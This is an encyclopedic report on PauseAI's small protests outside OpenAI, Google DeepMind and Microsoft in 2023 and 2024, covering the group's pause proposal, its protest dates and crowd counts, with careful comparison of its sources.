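# PauseAI pickets at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offices in 2023 and 2024

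## What PauseAI is and what it asked for

PauseAI is a campaign group that seeks an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. That month, people campaigning under its name demonstrated outside Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. Protesters returned to OpenAI in February and May 2024. The demonstrations were small and lawful, and much of the information about them comes from their organisers.

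Both campaigners and companies call such firms labs. A lab's product is a model, a program that gets its abilities from training. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program does well on the data it learns from. A frontier model is at least as capable as the best models of its time. PauseAI's organisers fear that a lab will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that nobody will be able to control it or any more intelligent system that follows.

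### The Pause letter

The group took its name and its central demand from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the institute dates to 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and had come out that month.

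The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs did not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, audited by independent outside experts, until any system that followed the protocols was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Meanwhile, policymakers were to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. Work on existing models could go on. The signatories wrote that AI development in general should continue, and that they were asking for a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models.

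The letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance, a weakness that Fortune (2023) pointed out within days. The Future of Life Institute also addressed the complaint, in its FAQ, that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It replied that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above a fixed amount.

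The labs did not stop. PauseAI (2023) still described the companies as "locked in a race" in its call for a protest in October 2023, seven months after the letter. In May 2024 OpenAI presented a more advanced version of its model while protesters stood outside its headquarters, according to KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*. The letter's fallback was government action, and PauseAI built its own programme on that.

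### How the group formed

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start the campaign because, in the words of PauseAI's *About Us*, he "couldn't ignore the existential risks" from AI any longer, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. PauseAI named the letter as the inspiration when it announced its first San Francisco protest in *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023). Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that the letter had also inspired the group's name, and that the Future of Life Institute had become its largest single funder. Goldman was describing the group's funding in 2026, which may have been different at the time of the first pickets.

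In May 2023 there was barely an organisation. The San Francisco organisers introduced themselves as a group of people concerned about AI safety, and gave a sign-up form and a link to a channel on Discord, a group chat platform. The group continued to work through Discord. PauseAI describes itself as consisting "almost exclusively of volunteers", whom it sorts into teams, each with a leader, a shared folder and a private Discord channel. Teams otherwise choose how to work.

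PauseAI now has an international legal entity, PauseAI Global, which runs the main website, and national groups, which look after local communities and set strategy in their own countries. The national groups typically have their own websites and legal entities, and their leaders meet regularly. In a later appeal to supporters, PauseAI claimed an organised presence in more than 15 countries on a total of $600,000 since 2023. Both figures are the group's own, but even if they are somewhat off, PauseAI had little money compared with the companies it picketed. KQED, citing CNBC, put OpenAI's value in May 2024 at more than $80 billion.

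PauseAI US organised the San Francisco protests of 2024. Its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, works from Berkeley. She holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. PauseAI lists PauseAI US among its national chapters, while Goldman calls it a separate organisation. Both descriptions fit, since PauseAI US runs its own campaigns and PauseAI Global coordinates between countries.

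PauseAI could accept AGI if someone found a way to develop it safely, The Decoder reported when the group protested at OpenAI in February 2024. No AGI, which protested with it, was strongly against developing AGI at all. PauseAI also rejects breaking the law in protest, and Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled the two founders of another group, Stop AI, who had pushed for it.

### The proposal

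PauseAI keeps a proposal on its website and revises it from time to time. The version of 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024) dates from near the end of the picketing period and is far more detailed than a protest sign could be.

PauseAI thinks the United States, or even California alone, should pause at once, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. But it argues that the pause has to become global, because no country or company will hold back its training runs for long while rivals carry on. Countries usually reach global agreements at summits. Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted another in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI wanted such summits to produce a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations.

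The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A lab would need the agency's approval before training any new model above a certain size (PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as an example) and again before releasing the model. The second approval would involve red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

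Above a much higher line, permission would depend on a guarantee of safety. The line has three parts, and a model that crosses any one of them counts as more powerful than GPT-4:

- more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs) in training;
- capabilities that its makers can expect to exceed GPT-4's.

The suggested size threshold for ordinary approval is a thousand times lower than the one for the ban. A model of ten billion parameters, for example, would need a permit, but the lab would not have to prove that it was safe to train unless the model exceeded the ban's limit on either computation or capability. The ban does not cover narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images.

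Enforcement would rely largely on tracking hardware. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and PauseAI argues that because few firms make them, inspectors could follow them from factory to data centre. It also proposes energy monitoring, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. These proposals cover verification more fully than the Pause letter did, but they are a list of methods and not yet a detailed inspection regime.

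PauseAI set no end date for the pause. Training beyond the line could resume only once somebody could guarantee safety. The group accepts that this may never happen, because the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want may have no solution, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". It believes even a controllable superintelligence should be created only under strong democratic control, since it would be too powerful for one company or country to hold. PauseAI has a separate condition for deployment, which is that independent testers must first find the model free of dangerous capabilities, but it warns against relying on such tests alone.

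Among its smaller measures, PauseAI would forbid training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, partly because both would slow the labs down. It concedes that its main tool, tracking chips, will become less effective as the cost of training keeps falling, so governments might eventually have to restrict the publication of new training methods and even the improvement of computer hardware. These restrictions would be much more intrusive than a pause on a few very large training runs, and PauseAI puts them forward only as policies to consider. It also admits that a badly executed pause could backfire.

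The proposal asks for much more than the letter did. It calls for an open-ended halt instead of a six-month pause, and it mainly addresses governments rather than labs. A lab could not deliver the treaty PauseAI wanted, but it could publicly support one. The organisers of the first San Francisco protest said they picketed OpenAI because they believed it was "in the perfect position to take responsibility" and support a pause.

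### Why GPT-4

GPT-4 was the limit because it was the most capable model available when the letter appeared. The San Francisco organisers wrote in May 2023 that OpenAI was in the lead with it. At the time, a ban on anything more powerful therefore meant that the labs could keep everything they had released but build nothing stronger. The ban was also easy to explain to a passer-by who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

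PauseAI kept this wording through the main run of protests. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported the same threshold in May 2024, when GPT-4 was already more than a year old. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) kept the limits on parameters and computation but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. It still called for the agency and the treaty. But it had lost some patience with summits, which had produced nothing legally binding, and it asked for a faster way of making treaties that no single country could veto.

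### The three labs and their offices

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was headquartered at 3180 18th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. California Globe reported that the company had about 40,000 square feet there and another 100,000 at 575 Florida Street when it agreed to take two buildings from Uber in Mission Bay. That deal, for 486,600 square feet, closed in October 2023, according to Fortune (2023). By August 2024 OpenAI had moved out of the 18th Street headquarters, The Real Deal reported in *OpenAI exits San Francisco HQ after Elon Musk stops paying rent* (2024). The OpenAI pickets of 2023 and 2024 all took place before that report.

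Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab. Its London office was at 8 Handyside Street in King's Cross.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the youngest of the three companies. Former OpenAI executives Daniela and Dario Amodei founded it in 2021. In the summer of 2023, it took 17,700 square feet at 394 Pacific Avenue in San Francisco (The Real Deal, 2023). The same year, it subleased roughly 240,000 square feet from the software company Slack at 500 Howard Street, in the city's Financial District (The Real Deal, 2026). In 2024, protesters could have picketed Anthropic within a few miles of OpenAI.

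It is doubtful that PauseAI picketed Anthropic in 2023 or 2024. PauseAI's dated list of protests, which runs to February 2024, has no entry for Anthropic, and a later index it made of its web pages contains no announcement of an Anthropic protest. This is decent evidence that the international organisation never called one in those years, but weaker evidence about PauseAI US, which could have announced a picket through its own channels.

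### Pickets, demands and dates

In this report, a picket is a lawful demonstration on the public pavement outside a company's office, in which the protesters don't block the entrance. PauseAI mostly used the word "protest", but it used "picket" for the demonstration it called for outside OpenAI on 20 May 2023.

The protesters made two kinds of demands. In a general pause demand, they called on everyone to stop training models above a stated capability, as in May 2024, when they called for a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4. In a lab-specific demand, they asked one named company to change a decision, policy or practice of its own. For example, in its announcement for 12 February 2024, PauseAI (2024) demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. Protesters could make either kind of demand outside one company's office. In October 2023 PauseAI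 asked all companies to say openly that they supported a pause in principle, which is a general demand even when someone makes it there.

Accounts differ on which protest came first. PauseAI's *About Us* names the one outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and Goldman repeats this. But PauseAI's dated list puts the Google DeepMind protest four days before Brussels and the OpenAI protest three days before. The list is the better guide because PauseAI wrote it closer to the events and dated each one.

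The dates below follow that list up to February 2024. The May and November 2024 dates come from the announcements by PauseAI (2024) and PauseAI (2024), and the June 2025 date, which falls after the main period, comes from *About Us*.

| Date | Place | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | London | Google DeepMind |
| 20 May 2023 | San Francisco | OpenAI |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | Microsoft |
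| 29 September 2023 | San Francisco | Not named on the list ("not officially PauseAI") |
| 21 October 2023 | Several countries | Governments, before the Bletchley Park summit |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| 12 February 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI |
| 13 May 2024 | Several countries | Governments, before the Seoul summit; OpenAI in San Francisco |
| November 2024 | Several countries | Meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco |
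| June 2025 | London | Google DeepMind |

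## The first pickets, May 2023

### The plan for Google DeepMind

PauseAI's picket at Google DeepMind is the best documented of its three protests in May 2023, because both the organisers' plan and a newspaper report survive. Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, did most of the preparation. PauseAI (2023) planned to be at DeepMind from noon to 2pm on Friday 19 May and from 5pm to 8pm on Monday 22 May. On the Saturday and Sunday, the campaigners planned to stand for two hours a day outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Tobacco Dock in Wapping. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members worry about AI. PauseAI described the weekend sessions as "awareness-raising/recruitment" and the DeepMind sessions as a protest. Its later list of protests has one entry for Google DeepMind, dated 19 to 22 May,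 which could suggest four days of protest there, although the plan was for five hours over two days.

The organisers hoped for up to 30 people. They wanted to make the public aware of the threat from AGI, put social pressure on DeepMind and other AI companies, and start a wider movement. They also wanted to set a precedent for a regular protest, possibly weekly.

The picketers worded their main demand both as a moratorium on developing AGI and as a global moratorium on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Both are demands for a general pause, but a lab could accept a ban on AGI and keep training larger models by arguing each time that the next one would fall short of AGI. A limit set at GPT-4 would require it to stop immediately.

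Stewart planned to bring a two-person banner with the PauseAI logo and to try to get stickers and pin badges made. He decided against printing placards in bulk, because time was short and he didn't know which messages would work best. People were welcome to make their own with cardboard and marker pen, and he could discuss funding with anyone who wanted to print some. He had similar doubts about flyers, so he planned to hand out copies of the Pause letter instead. He might also hand out a less moderate article from Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth.

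The organisers wanted the tone to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous rather than confrontational and disruptive". Speeches were more likely than singing or chanting, and some people might come in costume. The organisers planned to stay on the pavement and off private land, and to talk respectfully with DeepMind's employees and passers-by. They promised that nobody would risk arrest. Stewart was also to write a press release and announce the protest on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk. Most of this publicity would therefore reach people who had already heard the argument, like the two sessions outside the conference.

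### Two men and a stall

*Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023), a report in the Camden New Journal, a local weekly, describes two campaigners outside the DeepMind building, Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer, and Stewart. They had put up a banner and a table-top stall with academic papers and chocolate brownies. Both stressed that DeepMind was not their only target.

Stewart's case was mostly about how fast AI was advancing. He told Foot that a few years earlier people had expected to wait decades for AI as intelligent as humans, and now some thought it was years or even months away. He said this urgency made AI "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change". He added that experts inside the labs thought AI could be the most likely cause of human extinction, and that the economy wasn't ready for the disruption AI was already causing. He also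 borrowed an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had described the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as humanity's first contact with AI. Stewart thought humanity had lost that first battle, which led to polarisation, addiction and distrust, and that the systems then under development could be far more powerful.

Miller warned that an AI system able to improve itself might build a smarter system, which would build a smarter one still, so that progress would no longer depend on the pace of human researchers. People who work on AI risk call this take-off. He said AI might go from developing at a human pace to "suddenly becoming smarter than Albert Einstein". He also thought the danger was easy to miss, because AI gets more fun and more useful as it gets more dangerous, until it turns harmful.

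His argument works only if each round of improvement makes the next at least as easy, and he gave Foot no reason to think it would. Stewart's argument depends more on expert opinion, which was divided. A few weeks later, when PauseAI (2023) announced another London protest, it acknowledged that AI safety researchers had reached no consensus, with estimates of the risk ranging from 2% to 98% and averaging 30%. An average over such a wide range isn't very informative, and people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than other researchers. Still, even a 2% risk would be serious, and given this uncertainty, a pause is easier to defend than a confident forecast of doom. Miller compared the situation to the early days of climate change, when experts had raised concerns that the public had yet to take up.

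Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind, so he quoted its website, where the company promised to act as "responsible pioneers" and to look for ways to prevent short- and long-term risks.

The turnout was far below the 30 that the organisers had hoped for, though Foot seems to have seen only one of the two sessions. He did not give its date, but he wrote that BT's plan to shed 55,000 workers, some of whom AI would replace, dominated the British news that day. BT announced the plan on Thursday 18 May, so he was probably there on Friday 19 May rather than the following Monday. Nobody seems to have published an account of the Monday session, and more people may have come after work.

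Foot later called the picket the "first two-man demo" in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, and wrote that no other media had reported on it. The article appeared in the Islington Tribune shortly before PauseAI returned to DeepMind in June 2025, when Miller was director of PauseAI UK. Foot's claim to have been the only reporter is plausible, since even PauseAI left his original report out of the media coverage it listed with its protests, which included Politico, Wired and several podcasts.

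### The picket at OpenAI

The San Francisco picket was due to start at 1pm on Saturday 20 May outside OpenAI's headquarters on 18th Street and to last three days. Only one of those was a working day, which made the schedule a poor choice for meeting employees. The London organisers had scheduled theirs for working days and kept the weekend for the conference.

In the announcement, PauseAI asked for an international AI safety summit for policymakers and the public. It promised signs and a peaceful, respectful atmosphere. It quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that leaving general-purpose AI unregulated would be even dumber than getting rid of all seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits.

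Under the heading "Why at OpenAI?", the organisers cited OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 and its decision to open its models to plugins, which let a chatbot use outside services such as web search. They believed this decision had "accelerated the development of AI drastically", but didn't explain how. Plugins don't make the underlying model more capable, but they do make it more useful, which attracts customers and developers and gives rivals a reason to hurry. The organisers may have had this in mind.

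They also wrote that they had a lot of respect for OpenAI's work and for the people who worked there.

The organisers criticised one company's conduct from the start, since their complaint about plugins concerned a decision that OpenAI alone had made. But they asked OpenAI only to support a general pause. They did not make the obvious lab-specific demand, that OpenAI withdraw the plugins or at least release no more until someone had tested their effects.

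No record seems to survive of how many people came, who they were or whether OpenAI responded. PauseAI later listed the picket among its past protests, which is reasonable evidence that it took place. Foot also mentioned a protest in San Francisco at around the same time as the one in King's Cross, but he may only have been repeating what Stewart and Miller told him about the plans. It is even less certain that the picket lasted three days. PauseAI's list gives only 20 May for OpenAI, but the next entry, for DeepMind, gives a range of dates. The protesters may have stopped after the first day, or whoever compiled the list may have copied only the starting date.

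### Brussels

On Tuesday 23 May, PauseAI protested outside a Microsoft office in Brussels during an event on artificial intelligence. The protest was scheduled for 11:45 to 13:00 at the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer, which other accounts call the company's lobbying office. Politico counted five protesters. One placard read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all", according to Samoylov's *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, the newsletter of an allied group that advertised and lobbied for a moratorium.

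PauseAI targeted Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (PauseAI, 2023). It also said Microsoft was in a race with companies such as Google and Anthropic, and argued that this competition rewarded them for working on capabilities and neglecting safety. PauseAI thought Microsoft was in a good position to take responsibility and support a pause, and the San Francisco organisers had said almost the same about OpenAI.

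The press release, in Dutch and English, was addressed to governments. It began with a claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether readers would board a plane if half the engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. It then called for a summit on the grounds that neither companies nor countries would stop alone, much the same argument as in PauseAI's later proposal.

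This is a reasonable argument, but it weakens the case for protesting outside a company. If competition prevents Microsoft from stopping, five people on the pavement won't persuade it to. The best reply is that a company can support a rule for everyone even if it won't stop alone, and Microsoft's support would have made such a rule easier to pass. A summit also doesn't guarantee a pause, since competing governments can attend and agree to very little.

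Meindertsma made the same request in an interview three weeks later. He told Euronews (2023) that the "number one thing" was for one government to organise a summit and implement a moratorium. He wanted the European Union to take the lead. His greatest fear was that AI would learn to find zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that hackers can use before anyone has fixed them. If companies and governments had by then connected AI systems to power grids or weapons, a superintelligent system might be able to shut them down.

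By the time the interview appeared, the British government had agreed to part of this. On 7 June it announced that it would host the summit later held at Bletchley Park, but it had not agreed to a moratorium. There is no evidence that the pickets influenced the decision to host.

### Which protest came first

The DeepMind picket was first. The plans for the three protests and PauseAI's dated list both give this order. If both pickets began on time, the London picket started 33 hours before the San Francisco one, allowing for the time difference. Foot's remark about BT is the only independent evidence for the London date, which matters because a protest held only on the Monday evening would have come after OpenAI's.

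The San Francisco organisers had promised "the first protest in history to address AI safety", but by PauseAI's own dates the group had already held a protest that week. The London campaigners made a similar claim, which Foot's newspaper printed as "first ever" in quotation marks. Their claim is harder to rule out, but it is also hard to prove, because the press took little notice of a protest by two people.

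The two later accounts that put Brussels first may be one source, because Goldman may well have relied on PauseAI's own history. PauseAI may have meant "first" more narrowly, for example as the first protest by Meindertsma and the people around him, since Stewart had organised the London one. Brussels was also the one Politico covered, so it would have been easier to remember. But Stewart had planned to bring a PauseAI banner to King's Cross and had asked people to read PauseAI's code of conduct before they came, and Foot's newspaper reported a "Pause AI" demonstration, so there seems little reason not to count London as a PauseAI protest.

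### The weekly protest that never happened

PauseAI held four more protests in London that June and July, none of them at DeepMind. On 8 June it protested in Parliament Square, urging the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to lead on a pause (PauseAI, 2023). On 29 June it protested at the government's Office for AI in Whitehall. The protests of 13 and 18 July were both outside the Foreign Office, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* later confirmed the location. A demonstration also took place at University College London on 24 May, but PauseAI lists it as not officially its own.

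After the second DeepMind session, the next four protests came at intervals of 17, 21, 14 and 5 days, which was frequent for a new group but not weekly. PauseAI's list of protests, which runs to February 2024, has no further entry for DeepMind. A couple of people might have gone back with a banner without telling anyone, but a regular event would probably have been listed, because the list includes even protests that were not officially PauseAI's.

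The list also seems to be more than a copy of old announcements. In late June, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) advertised protests in London on 29 June and in the Netherlands on 12 July. PauseAI's list includes the London protest but not the July one, though it does include a protest in the Netherlands on 11 August. Probably the organisers postponed the Dutch protest and whoever kept the list recorded the change.

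Some campaigners still targeted the companies. On 16 June, protesters gathered in Melbourne, where *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) had invited people to demonstrate at a convention centre during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But in London the summer's protests were all aimed at people in government. In June PauseAI wanted Britain to pause alone, as an example to other countries before the summit. Two weeks later PauseAI (2023) appealed to the United Nations Security Council, because national governments were under competitive pressure too. The Council was about to hold its first meeting on the risks of AI, with Britain in the chair.

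In the same announcement, PauseAI wrote, "We cannot expect AI companies to voluntarily stop training new AI models". By its count, more than 33,000 people had signed the Pause letter, to no effect. Stewart was still organising in July, as the contact for the protest on the 18th. PauseAI asked people to come to the Foreign Office for an hour on the afternoon of the Security Council meeting.

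## International protest days and the size of the crowds

### How PauseAI organised a protest day

After a summer of small protests outside British ministries, PauseAI tried to reach several governments at once by coordinating protests in different countries on the same day. It held the first of these international protest days on Saturday 21 October 2023, eleven days before the Bletchley Park summit, and another on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit.

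A protest day needed little central organisation. PauseAI chose the date and put up one web page with its reasons for protesting, its demands, a press release and a list of cities. Most cities had a link to a local sign-up form or Facebook event. People whose country was missing could propose it on Discord. Some of the organisers were from outside PauseAI, such as the group Align the World, which ran the October protest in Ottawa.

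Local organisers also chose the location. In an undated guide, PauseAI advised them to pick a place that was easy to reach and suited their message, such as a parliament, a ministry or a company's headquarters. They could write their own press release, and PauseAI offered to help with it and to refund printing costs. It recommended handing out flyers near the site exactly a week before the protest, at the same hour, because people who pass by weekly might be there again on the day.

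PauseAI told organisers that the most important thing was to "just do it", since even a one-person protest could have a big impact if the media covered it. A city's place on the list therefore shows only that somebody had agreed to organise a protest there, not that a crowd attended.

### 21 October 2023

For the first protest day, PauseAI asked policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once somebody has it. It asked companies to speak up for a pause in principle, especially those whose leaders had signed statements that AI could kill everyone. It asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth and "be the adult in the room".

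Of these requests, only the one to policymakers would have stopped any AI development. A company could have met the request made to it by issuing a press statement and gone on training models. But the request to policymakers had the same weakness as the AGI moratorium that the first DeepMind picketers wanted, because a lab can always argue that its next model will fall short of superintelligence.

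PauseAI could see that the hosts would refuse. Its press release quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as saying that pausing AI development "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. On the web page, PauseAI blamed the lack of stronger laws on lobbying, since politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies.

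The organisers gave conflicting figures for the number of places. The day before the protest, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, announced seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. PauseAI's press release announced protests in eight countries, leaving out Boston and adding Jerusalem and Berlin.

Each total matches its own list, so the totals probably differ because the lists were made at different times. In September, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* advertised protests in Jerusalem, Germany, Brussels and Italy, but did not yet mention Melbourne, Ottawa or Copenhagen. The press release shares cities with both the September list and Elmore's, so PauseAI probably wrote it between the two, and the Jerusalem and Berlin protests probably fell through afterwards. Israel had been at war since 7 October, which may be why the Jerusalem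 protest did not go ahead. Seven locations in six countries is the safer figure because Elmore published it on the eve of the protest, but it still counts planned protests. Afterwards, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told its readers that voices around the world had united, but did not name the cities or say how many people had come.

In London the protesters were to meet in Parliament Square. For San Francisco, both Elmore and PauseAI gave only the city and a link to a Facebook event, so the exact spot remains unknown. There is no good reason to count the San Francisco protest as a picket at OpenAI. A participant wrote about pedestrians and honking cars but didn't mention a lab. When a reader asked why the protesters were targeting the scaling of models rather than hardware development, an organiser, almost certainly Elmore, replied that this protest was "aimed more at governments" and their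 plans for regulation. Three weeks earlier, Elmore had led a protest at Meta's office on Howard Street.

PauseAI's page didn't list a site for the other cities either. Most groups probably protested at a public building or in a square, since the demands were mostly addressed to governments, and London, The Hague, Ottawa and Copenhagen are all seats of national government. However, London's is the only site on record.

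### Who came in San Francisco

The only head count from that day comes from a participant's comment on the LessWrong copy of Elmore's notice, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, which put the San Francisco crowd at 30 to 40. The participant had already met about 80% of them through the Bay Area's effective altruism, AI alignment and rationality communities. (The rationality community is a loose network, many of them LessWrong readers, who try to reason more clearly and often worry about AI.) Some of the crowd may have come straight from one of the rationality community's social events. In the comments on *Berkeley California USA ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023), the notice of a gathering for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, somebody offered to take a group to the protest and back.

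The same participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past during its two hours, or between 50 and 100 for each protester, and that perhaps one group in four took a flyer. These are one person's impressions, but the participant had no obvious wish to flatter the organisers and added that PauseAI had not so far sparked an independent protest movement.

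The organiser and protesters then argued about whether it had been worth it. The organiser thought the October protest and the one at Meta had been cheap, at about $2,000 each, excluding her salary. The participant replied that the protesters bore most of the cost, because many of them had time worth $100 an hour or more, and put the realistic figure above $10,000. That looks a little high, since 35 people for two hours at $100 an hour comes to $7,000. The estimate would have to include some travel time or assume a higher rate. Another protester objected that an hour at the weekend is worth less than an hour in the working week, and said that in retrospect they would have paid to be there.

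One critic in the same discussion thought that protesting was a waste of time for most people with a background in AI safety, who would do better to read and write papers. This objection is strongest when most of the protesters have that background, as they may have here, because people from outside the field would give up almost no safety research to attend. The participant who made the count thought most of the benefit would come if the protests grew much larger, which requires people to attend the small ones first. Another commenter argued that if people hear academic arguments about extinction but never see anyone angry enough to protest, they'll conclude that nobody takes the danger seriously. This is a better argument for a small protest, because it doesn't depend on persuading any official.

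### 13 May 2024

The organisers reused much of their October material for the second protest day. In an early draft of the web page, PauseAI repeated its three requests word for word and called 13 May a Saturday, as 21 October had been. It removed the passage on lobbying and changed its range for the average estimated probability that AI destroys humanity from 14–40% to 9–40%. The draft listed only two cities, San Francisco and Berlin.

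In a passage that DailyAI quoted, PauseAI later described the goal as convincing "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend the summit that they alone could fix the problem. The summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* says South Korea had agreed to host a "mini virtual summit", and KQED, citing Reuters, reported that far fewer people would attend and that Brazil's government was among those staying away. Protesting in the ministers' home countries therefore made more sense than sending people to Seoul.

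*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that "20 or so" protesters chanted outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in London. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that the way AI companies treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models showed they could not be trusted. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had noticed much less demand for freelance work since ChatGPT came out, though she was protesting mainly because she feared what later models might do. Both complaints about work were unrelated to extinction, and both became much more common at the 2026 protests.

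About a dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that morning. The site suited the day's purpose because OpenAI was expected at the summit. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, told KQED he hoped the regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies have no right to unleash increasingly advanced AI unilaterally. Some of the protesters had brought signs addressed to OpenAI's staff.

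The San Francisco protest is the only one on either day known to have taken place at a lab's office. PauseAI had planned the day around ministers, but this protest became a picket because local organisers could choose the site and OpenAI was nearby.

Gordon reported protests in 13 countries, and DailyAI reported them in 14 cities. Both figures can be right if exactly one country had two protests and the rest had one each. The United States did have two, in San Francisco and New York, but a second protest in Germany or Australia would make one of the figures wrong. Neither article has a full list of the protests. Both reporters may have got their number from PauseAI, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm much.

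### Counting the protesters

The two protest days included about 21 local protests, if everything on the organisers' lists went ahead, and crowd counts exist for three of them. Press reports of the February 2024 OpenAI protest gave the crowd size only as "dozens". London has the longest series, because PauseAI returned to Google DeepMind in June 2025 and marched through King's Cross in February 2026.

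*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* puts attendance at the 2025 protest at about 60, and *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's report on the 2026 march, gives a similar figure of "just a few dozen". PauseAI claimed that more than 300 people joined the march on 28 February 2026. Transformer reported a peak of about 300 and added that Pull the Plug, a new group that helped to organise the march, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion assembly at the end.

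The table sets out the counts for protests that PauseAI organised or helped to organise.

| Date | Place | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 (probably) | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Foot, reporter |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | Politico |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco, site unknown | 30–40 | A participant, in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | "Dozens" | Press reports |
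| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About 12 | KQED |
| 13 May 2024 | Science ministry, London | About 20 | Gordon |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | About 60 | *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* |
| | | "A few dozen" | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI company offices, London | Over 300 | PauseAI |
| | | About 300 at peak | Transformer |
| | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, through Transformer |

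In San Francisco the numbers seem to fall from 30 or 40 in October 2023 to a dozen the following May, but the October protest was on a Saturday afternoon and the May one on a Monday morning, when most people are at work. The February protest was also on a Monday, but PauseAI scheduled it for 4.30pm to 6pm so people could come after work. Such differences in timing could account for the whole decline. The London figures rise every time, although the first is from a lunchtime session where Foot may have missed people who came late or left early.

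Crowd estimates also differed because people counted different things. A reporter who stays for fifteen minutes sees fewer people than attend over two hours. The estimates of 300 and 500 for the 2026 march differ mostly because the first is the peak attendance and the second is the total for the day. Participants see the whole event but may overestimate attendance because they want it to have gone well.

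PauseAI advised its organisers to stand close together and crop their photographs tightly, to "make it feel more crowded". This is common and sensible advice for publicity, but nobody can use such photographs to check a head count.

### How large was "largest ever"?

In October 2023 PauseAI expected its protest day to be the largest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", and it was almost certainly right. The highest earlier count in the table is five, so the San Francisco protest alone would have been at least six times as large as the previous record.

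If all seven cities had matched San Francisco, the total would have been between 210 and 280 people. The true figure was probably lower, because few places have as many people worried about AI as the Bay Area. For May 2024, 12 to 20 people in each of 14 cities gives a total between 170 and 280. That is also likely to be too high, since London and San Francisco were presumably among the bigger protests. These rough estimates suggest that PauseAI doubled the number of cities without bringing out many more people, and that neither protest day's worldwide turnout was as large as the London march of 2026.

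PauseAI also called that march the largest ever protest "focused specifically on AI". Transformer called it only the biggest in the United Kingdom, and noted that the numbers were tiny compared with London's massive protests for other causes.

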